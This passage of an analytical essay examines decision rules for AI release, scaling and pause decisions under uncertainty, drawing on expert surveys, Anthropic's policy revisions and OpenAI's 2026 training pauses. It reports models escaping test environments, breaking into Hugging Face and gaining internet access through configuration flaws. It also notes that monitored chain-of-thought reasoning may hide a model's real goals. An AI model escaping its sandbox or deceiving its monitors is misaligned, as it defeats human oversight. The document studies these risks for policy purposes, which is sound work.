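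A threshold policy could avoid both extremes by requiring stronger evidence of danger for more burdensome precautions, much as Hill's rule requires more confidence for bigger decisions. For example, a developer could add classifiers unless the upper probability of danger is below 5%, but delay a release only if that probability is above 20%. The right figures depend on the harm, and for a possible catastrophe both might have to be far lower. A developer can also limit a model's use at first, which limits the possible damage while producing evidence. Anthropic, for example, first used Model 2 only inside the company, in places with better controls, before using it more widely.

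## Scaling and pause decisions: ignorance about both courses

A developer that delays a release still has the model and can keep testing it. Deciding whether to train the next model is harder, because that model doesn't exist yet and a pause may change what other companies do. Much of the public argument about pausing starts from estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

### What experts say about catastrophe

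For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed in late 2023 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and worded the cause in several ways.

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
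|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so it should not get a higher probability than AI advances in general. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high, which suggests that the answers depend a good deal on the wording.

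*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports much lower figures from a 2022 tournament. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so the question excluded futures in which people survive but lose control. The median probabilities that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were higher, at about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

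Both sets of answers are several years old, and opinions may have shifted as AI improved.

### What an average hides

Suppose five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and five put it at 20%. The mean is about 10%, which none of them believes. Averaging the logarithms of their odds, another common method, gives about 1.6%, so the choice of method changes the answer by a factor of about six. In the survey of AI researchers, the mean was two to three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

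The mean is still enough for a one-off expected value calculation if the decision-maker thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. The median is a worse guide here because it ignores how high the highest answers are. In the example, more than 99% of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the experts who say 20% are right. A precaution that requires little sacrifice may be worthwhile at both 0.38% and 16%, in which case decision-makers can take it without settling the dispute.

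The mean doesn't show how much there is to gain from further evidence. Suppose a pause is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. Finding out which expert was best informed could change the decision with the split panel, but not if all ten experts had said 10%. The mean also doesn't show how much evidence each answer rests on, so Lohn would ask about that too.

A larger problem is that these surveys did not ask how much a pause would change the probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts that probability at 30% might oppose a pause because they expect it to make no difference, while someone who puts it at 2% might support a pause that could halve it.

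### When holding back has unknown costs

In the release table, holding a model back had a value of 0. Suppose the value of holding it back could instead be anywhere from -20 to 0, perhaps because a less careful company takes the lead or because the model would have found security flaws before criminals did. The experts' range for the chance of danger is still 0.1% to 8%.

| Option | Worst case, if holding costs nothing | Worst case, if holding costs 0 to 20 |
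|---|---|---|
| Release | −70.80 | −70.80 |
| Restricted release | −2.48 | −2.48 |
| Hold | 0 | −20 |

Holding was the best option under gamma-maximin in the original table, but restricted release is now. The switch happens once the possible loss from holding exceeds 2.48. The information about the model has not changed, so the earlier advice to hold depended on treating the effects of holding as known.

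Maximality still permits all three options. It would exclude holding only if the cost were certain to exceed 2.48, because restricted release would then be better across the whole range.

Under worst-case reasoning, holding is still better than full release if those are the only choices, since −20 is better than −70.80. But "be cautious" is incomplete advice when every option could do harm, because the right choice depends on how bad each option could be. A pause across a whole company or industry also has more unknown effects than a delay to one product.

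### DiGiovanni on possibilities nobody has listed

These unknown effects might be so large that nobody can say whether working for a pause does more good than harm. The essay series that includes *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) makes this kind of argument to people who want to do the most good for everyone, including people in the distant future.

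An earlier essay in the series describes a hypothetical person deciding whether to work toward an AI pause. A pause could give safety researchers and governments time to catch up. But it might come while models are still too different from the dangerous ones for the research to be useful later. Unused computing power could also build up and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends, and only the careful companies might comply. After weighing these possibilities, the person can only put the probability that a pause would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe between 45% and 65%, which are illustrative figures.

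A little more evidence doesn't help such a person decide. If a letter supporting a pause went from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, every probability in the credal set might rise slightly, but some would still be below 50%.

Whether a pause is good in expectation depends on the size of its effects as well as its chance of success. If a successful pause lowers the risk by 4 percentage points and a failed one raises it by 1, a pause reduces the expected risk by 1.25 points even at a 45% chance of success, the low end of the interval. If success and failure each change the risk by 2 points, the expected effect ranges from an increase of 0.2 points to a reduction of 0.6, so its direction is indeterminate.

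DiGiovanni's further argument concerns unawareness: some important possibilities have never occurred to the person deciding. DiGiovanni therefore adds a catch-all hypothesis for everything the person has not thought of. Each hypothesis, including the catch-all, can turn out in many specific ways, and the person considers every reasonable set of probabilities for them. The person then compares courses of action by a rule like maximality.

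The catch-all can easily dominate the result. Suppose the listed scenarios have a total probability of 80%, and a pause lowers the risk in them by an average of 1 percentage point. If its average effect in the unlisted scenarios could be anything from a 10-point reduction to a 10-point increase, its overall effect could be anything from a 2.8-point reduction to a 1.2-point increase.

The person also can't assume that the unlisted scenarios resemble the listed ones. People who like to act may think of more reasons why acting would help, and everyone's list depends on what they have read and whom they talk to. Splitting the scenarios into finer categories doesn't remove the problem, because each category still contains unlisted details that could change the result.

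DiGiovanni's worked example is AI control, or limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it has bad goals. Work on control might prevent a takeover, but it might also make companies complacent. DiGiovanni guesses that it could change the probability of a permanent takeover by hostile AI systems by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points, but stresses that these figures are wild guesses. It's also uncertain how good or bad each long-term outcome would be. A campaign for a pause faces the same two problems, since it might not bring about the intended pause, and the pause might not have the intended effect.

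### Best guesses, options and evidence

A defender of precise probabilities would say that people should act on their best guess. Someone forced to choose a figure between 45% and 65% would probably choose one above 50%, and the record of superforecasters shows that such guesses can contain information about messy political questions. Maximality discards this information. When the possible gains and losses are equal, it treats a range of 45% to 65% the same as one of 10% to 90%, because both include probabilities on each side of 50%.

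A related reply is that unlisted possibilities should cancel out, because we have no reason to expect them to favour either side. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of a bias is different from knowing that it averages to zero. That seems right as a point about evidence, but a person still has to act. The series suggests choosing on other moral grounds when the overall consequences are indeterminate. It's not obvious that those grounds are firmer than a weak best guess about the consequences.

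Another reply is to preserve options. A developer can end a short pause, which is a good reason to prefer one to an irreversible step that could lead to extinction. But pausing can also close options. A rival may gain a lead that the developer can't make up, or the public may stop listening to warnings if nothing happens during the pause.

The third reply is to gather evidence, which helps only if it could change the decision. According to the essays, research on the easier questions may leave the overall direction as indeterminate as before. That is a danger for someone estimating the effect of a pause on the distant future. DiGiovanni accepts that unawareness matters much less for more limited goals. For example, a company that wants to know whether a model in training can reach the internet can list most of the routes and test them.

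### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic used to say it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

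Whether a lone pause raises the risk depends largely on how rivals respond. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if Anthropic continues. If Anthropic pauses, the chance falls to 2% if its rivals follow and rises to 7% if they race ahead. Pausing is then safer only if the probability that they follow is above 40%. If we know only that this probability lies between 20% and 60%, the chance of a catastrophe after a pause is between 4% and 6%, and the comparison is indeterminate.

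Anthropic published no such estimate, so its claim is plausible but hard to check. A pause could also change the probability that others follow, because it would show that a leading company believes the danger is serious enough to justify giving up revenue.

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that any developer whose models pass a capability threshold make a "strong argument" that those models will not cause a catastrophe. For AI that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, the argument should cover outside attackers, malicious insiders and the models' own goals. It should also address whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since they may have produced much of it.

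Anthropic admits that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and says outside bodies should ideally judge them. The standard places the burden of proof on the developer, so a lack of evidence counts against going ahead. But Anthropic does not promise to meet the standard alone.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and has defended it, and Williams and Freund summarise his case in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. He argues that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. He also thinks that sufficient regulation is unlikely for now and that the highest level of security is not currently possible. The point about incentives is especially relevant to reporting ignorance. If a company must stop work when its staff cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold,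 they have a strong reason to decide that they can rule it out.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change, arguing that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public attention, and an actual pause could have spurred others to act. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but justifies continuing will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. They add that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation.

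But Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the earlier policy already had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. They prefer honesty about these limits to a promise that the company would not keep. This is a reasonable judgement about the policy as a document, but it leaves open whether the promise, however weak, made a pause more likely than it is now.

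Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, describes two cases in which the company still commits to delaying "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could automate AI research:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

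Both commitments apply only when Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, which it accepts it will often lack. It is therefore not committed to delay when it knows little about them, whereas under the old policy, knowing little about a model counted against continuing. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

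The threshold also depends on a trend that is hard to interpret. One way to cross it, as in the August Risk Report, is for automation to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would not count a case in which automation only offset a slowdown elsewhere and kept progress steady, because that steady trend might well continue. But if the slowdown ended, progress could speed up quickly, and the earlier trend would have given little warning.

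### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 after two warnings. In July, its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach its Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to test its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. Like a restricted release, the smaller runs limited the possible harm while still producing information.

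The company also introduced a rule for individual runs. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are supposed to pause the activity. Ignorance therefore counts against continuing, which is easy to defend when a pause only briefly interrupts one run. The monitoring itself is a greater burden, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

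A lack of alarms is only limited evidence of safety because part of the monitoring relies on a model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real goals. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce this problem.

Within weeks, OpenAI had learned more about Astra from further tests. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI had already tightened security when it only suspected this, so the finding confirmed the earlier precaution and prompted new ones.

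The second pause followed another breach. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

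OpenAI then set its most capable models to attack the training environment. The models escaped from strengthened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had left a few connections open for services such as logging and identity checks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes OpenAI as saying that nearly all these services had flaws that allowed some access. OpenAI resumed training without internet access and will restore that access only when it thinks its safeguards are good enough.

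The September breach suggests that OpenAI restarted in August on weaker evidence than it realised. The later tests were better because they looked for failures directly, and because the company responded by removing internet access instead of trying to prove every connection safe.

Anthropic, which had reported incidents of its own, chose differently in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had better safeguards or was just more confident in them.

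### What a wait is worth

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation under which every frontier developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Governments could also block risky training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Amodei opposes a general pause.

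A wait like this can be worthwhile because of what the developer learns. Suppose that using the new model is worth 10 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, as for full release in the earlier table, and that stopping is worth 0. During the wait, the developer runs tests that detect 80% of dangerous models and never flag a safe one. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, going ahead only if the tests find no danger has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 200p, including the cases where the developer stops.

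| Chance of danger | Best choice without a wait | Value without a wait | Value with a wait | Most the wait is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Continue | 8.99 | 9.79 | 0.80 |
| 1% | Stop | 0 | 7.90 | 7.90 |
| 4% | Stop | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 8% | Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for test results is most valuable when the choice between continuing and stopping is close. When the chance of danger is 8%, waiting has no value, because the tests miss so many dangerous models that even a clean result wouldn't justify continuing. If the delay causes a loss of 1, waiting is the best choice when the chance of danger is between about 0.13% and 4.3%. An analyst who can't say whether the chance is 0.5% or 2% therefore doesn't know whether continuing is better than stopping, but does know that waiting is better than either.

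Better tests matter more than extra days. At a 1% chance of danger, the wait would be worth 1.90 instead of 7.90 if the tests found only 20% of dangerous models. With a saturated test, a 90-day wait could yield almost no information, although the developer could still use the time to improve its safeguards, a benefit the table does not count.

Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after the August pause that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than follow a fixed delay. Her approach fits the calculation better, since some tests take a week and others might take a year. But a company under commercial pressure can persuade itself that it has had enough time, whereas outsiders can easily check whether 60 days have passed. A law could set a minimum wait and also require certain results before work continues.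 It would bind competitors in the same country, so a company that paused would lose less ground to them, though this wouldn't reduce the fear of foreign rivals.

### Who has to prove what

A burden-of-proof rule determines what happens while the evidence is missing. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Under this rule, ignorance is always a reason not to build, and nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

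The rule makes most sense if the worst outcome is permanent and a ban does limited harm. The ban leaves other kinds of AI alone, so people could still have many of the benefits. But it could also have unknown effects, such as secret development by a government that ignores it. The consensus the rule requires may also be impossible to reach. AI researchers disagreed widely about the danger in 2023, and some of the evidence that would settle the matter might come only from the banned systems. Supporters can reply that if nobody can show a system is safe without building it, that is a good reason not to build it.

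OpenAI has moved towards a rule that applies one step at a time. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a distant goal because new abilities appear at each level. In November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

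Scaling one step at a time produces evidence that an outright ban would not. But each decision relies on the last model being a good guide to the next, which was the difficulty with the untested Model B. A long series of safe steps would be weak evidence about a step that gives a model a new ability, such as deceiving its testers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and say the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

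Resilience is attractive under ignorance because it can help in many scenarios, including some that nobody has listed. Better computer security, for example, is useful whether an attack comes from a criminal, a government or an escaped model. Resilience also has fewer ways to backfire than a ban. But it depends on there being time to respond and people left to recover. Someone who assigns even a small probability to a sudden, permanent loss of control has reason to want a limit on scaling as well.

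Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, automated research could improve AI's capabilities faster than the evidence about its safety, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a safety argument is sound. A rule that requires strong evidence before each step would then cause longer waits as AI improved, even if the models were no more dangerous.
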